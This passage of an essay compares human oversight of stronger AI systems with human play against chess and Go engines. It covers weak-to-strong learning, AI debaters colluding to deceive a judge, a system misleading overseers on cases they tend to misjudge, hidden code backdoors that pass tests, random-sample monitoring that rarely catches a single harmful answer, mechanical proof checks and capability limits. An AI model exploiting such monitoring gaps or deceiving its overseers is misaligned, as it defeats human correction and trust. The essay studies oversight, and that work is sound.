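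In one of the tests, which used chess puzzles, the larger model recovered more than 40 per cent of the gap when its teacher was only slightly weaker, but almost none of it when the teacher was much weaker. The models are old now, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

A student can outperform its teacher if it already knows something about the task and the teacher's mistakes are too inconsistent to imitate. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when networks trained on weak players' games played better than those players. But if the teacher makes the same mistake consistently, the student can learn it. Human overseers are likely to make consistent mistakes about moves like AlphaZero's quiet queen retreat, which most players would reject.

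### How oversight differs from playing

An overseer doesn't have to outplay the system. A chess player must commit to a move, but an overseer can reject a plan, ask for a simpler one or limit what the system is allowed to do. Shin Jin-seo took a similar approach against KataGo. Starting with a two-stone advantage, he settled much of the board early, giving up chances to gain more in return for a position he could control. An overseer who accepts only plans that people can check will also lose some of the benefit of a stronger system.

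Overseers can also use other AI systems, for example by comparing one company's model with another's, as the team ZackS compared Shredder with Fritz. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* discusses combining answerers that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If five of them made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. But five copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so the majority may be no better than a single copy. Engels and colleagues add that capable debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

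Other differences make oversight harder than chess. A game ends with a result that both sides accept, but a company may wait years to find out whether an AI system's investment plan was good, and even then the outcome may have been luck. Without quick results, overseers can't easily learn when to trust the system. Even in chess, it is hard to tell from results whether the people are contributing anything, because nearly every top correspondence game now ends in a draw.

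Stockfish also doesn't choose its moves to impress the person reading its analysis. Developers often train language models on human approval, which can reward answers that merely look good. A system that tried to mislead its overseers would look for cases they tend to misjudge, as a dishonest debater would. An overseer who judges 99 per cent of ordinary answers correctly could be wrong much more often about that system's answers.

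The last difference is speed. Correspondence players have days for each move, but a system may give thousands of answers a day. If it gives 10,000 and people spend ten minutes checking each, the work takes about 210 people full time. A smaller team can check a random sample, which is a good way to detect harmful answers that a system gives often but a very poor way to stop a rare disaster. Suppose the team checks 1 per cent of the answers and notices half of the harmful ones it sees. If the system gives 500 harmful answers, the team has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. If it gives only one, the chance of catching it is 0.5 per cent.

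### Mathematics and the mechanical check

In some parts of mathematics, people hardly need to judge the steps of a proof anymore. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI system, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

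Extra time and people would have been a poor substitute for the computer checks that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read the 17 million lines that were checked, and might not understand any of them. He also reports that the checks confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in less than a month.

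The program confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but people still have to check that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. That is a much smaller job than checking the argument, and experts can do it without being able to find the proof themselves. A forced checkmate is also easier to check than to find, though on a far smaller scale.

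A mechanical check can also keep up with an AI system working quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a start-up whose system completed a proof related to quantum computing on the third day of a run. The system then improved the result twice, and the proof checker Lean accepted the final version.

Few other tasks can be checked so completely. Tests can show that a program gives the right answer in particular cases, but not that it always will. In Engels and colleagues' code game, a hidden backdoor counted as successful only if the program still passed all its original tests. For medical advice or a business plan, people can't fully define a correct answer.

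### What is likely to suffice

The table gives rough judgements about what would let a competent person oversee a much stronger system.

| Task | More time | More people | Other AI systems | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced checkmate | Usually enough | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Complete |
| Quiet chess move | Helps strong players | Helps a little | Probably necessary | Only in small endgames |
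| Proof with millions of lines | Not enough | Not enough | Can shorten or explain it | Complete, once people have checked the statement |
| Large computer program | Helps | Helps if they divide the code | Helps to find faults | Partial |
| Medical or business advice | Helps with facts people can look up | Helps if they know different things | Helps if their mistakes differ | None for the advice as a whole |
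| Decision within seconds | Unavailable | Unavailable | Necessary | Can enforce simple limits |

Extra time and people help most when overseers can break a question into pieces they already know how to judge, and much less if everyone misjudges the same piece. Other AI systems can help judge that piece, but the overseers then have to decide whether to trust those systems too.

### Keeping the gap small

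Developers could limit how far AI systems get ahead of their overseers instead of improving the overseers. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but companies could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

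Clark quotes a related statement by senior figures at several AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It says society "may need the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight, but that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

A limit requires a way to measure the gap. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gives the company's perplexity figures but argues that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

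A limit on general ability could also leave large gaps in particular tasks, like the gap between people and engines in chess. A model below the agreed limit could still be much better than its overseers at writing code or finding security flaws, so the overseers would need separate measurements for the tasks where a mistake would be most dangerous.
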